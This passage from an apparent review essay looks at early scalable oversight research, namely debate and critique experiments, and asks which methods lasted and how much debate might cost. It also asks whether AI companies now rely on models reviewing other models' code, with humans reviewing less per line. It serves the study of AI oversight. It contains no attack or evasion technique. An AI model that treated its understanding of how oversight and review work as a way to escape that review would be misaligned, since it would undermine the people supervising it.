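There is somewhat better evidence that the field attracted new people, which Ord had considered one of the best uses of early effort. Elasky's team and Pallavi Sudhir's team both adapted designs from debate studies of 2023 and 2024, and neither includes anyone who worked on the studies it adapted. Published methods gave these newcomers a place to start, but interest in AI was growing so fast that many would have joined the field anyway.

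### What researchers left behind

Work tied to particular models did not hold up well in later research. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 drafts of each argument and showed judges the answers in both orders to cancel out order bias. Kenton and colleagues found that generating more drafts, using both orders, giving judges worked examples and asking them to reason step by step all had little effect on accuracy. The cross-examination techniques from the 2022 sandwiching experiment stayed in use longer. Recchia's team reused them in 2025, but the results were disappointing.

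Later teams soon replaced the judging interface or did without one. Michael and colleagues had built a website that arranged the debaters' quotations in story order and showed judges the score they would get for each possible answer. Khan and colleagues used their own web interface for judging. Several later teams replaced people with model judges, which don't need a website. Elasky and colleagues also stopped letting judges ask questions, after questions had no significant effect on accuracy in early trials.

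Tests went out of date too. Elasky and colleagues settled on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, the hardest suitable questions they could find. Anyone who spent 2022 perfecting an experiment on MMLU would have needed new questions soon afterwards. Waiting looks right for this kind of work.

### Whether any company uses these methods

In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's 2024 announcement about CriticGPT comes close, but it describes work that was only starting.

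The same paper's account of how companies check AI-written code is a better counterexample. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describes a process that relies on automatic reviews and controls over what the AI agents receive, with people stepping in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output.

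So companies do use models to check models on a large scale. Whether this refutes the claim depends on what counts as scalable oversight. In the critique experiments, a person made the final judgement and the model helped that person notice more. Under Cherny's process, nobody has to understand the code before it goes into use. A second copy of Astra is also as capable as the first, so this is not a weak overseer supervising a strong model. There is no documented link between these reviews and the early experiments, and any company with a good programming model would probably have tried such reviews anyway.

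Judging by published work, the claim therefore holds for debate, but it holds for critiques only under a fairly strict definition. The claim also covers only documented methods, and companies may use others that they have never described.

The paper also argues that the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm reviewers long before models write anything that experts cannot understand. It found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had grown while human reviewers were commenting less per line of code. Most of the early experiments did not address this problem. A debate judge, for example, usually considers one difficult question at a time. The book-summary project was an exception because its raters checked only a sample of the model's work, and this sampling may be more useful now than the project's method of dividing up a novel.

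### How much debate might cost

Michael suggested in 2024 that one reason debate had not gone further was that models were not very good at debating or judging. He thought that fixing this would take a lot of human feedback. He expected debate to need the kind of investment that companies already made in RLHF before it could compete, which would favour organisations with plenty of money and computing power.

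Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 human comparisons to train models on summaries alone. That was about ten times the 6,476 human judgements that Khan and colleagues collected in a then unusually big debate study, and those were used to test debate, not to train the debaters. If Michael is right, small academic experiments can help researchers choose a design, but their results may underestimate what a well-funded version could do.

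People can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result, much as they could in 2023 by saying that the models were too weak. Companies also had a reason to invest in RLHF, because people clearly preferred the models it produced. Debate had no comparable result. Michael acknowledged that researchers had shown debate could make a supervisor more accurate, but not that training with it made models more truthful. It was also unclear how a judge's choice between two wrong answers would improve a model.

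Michael thought it was hard to reduce the risk of such an investment in advance, but a company could raise its spending in stages. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that more training would make their judge's decisions even more accurate. A team could double the amount of human feedback several times and check whether accuracy on new questions keeps improving. If it stops improving early, a lack of money is probably not what limits debate.
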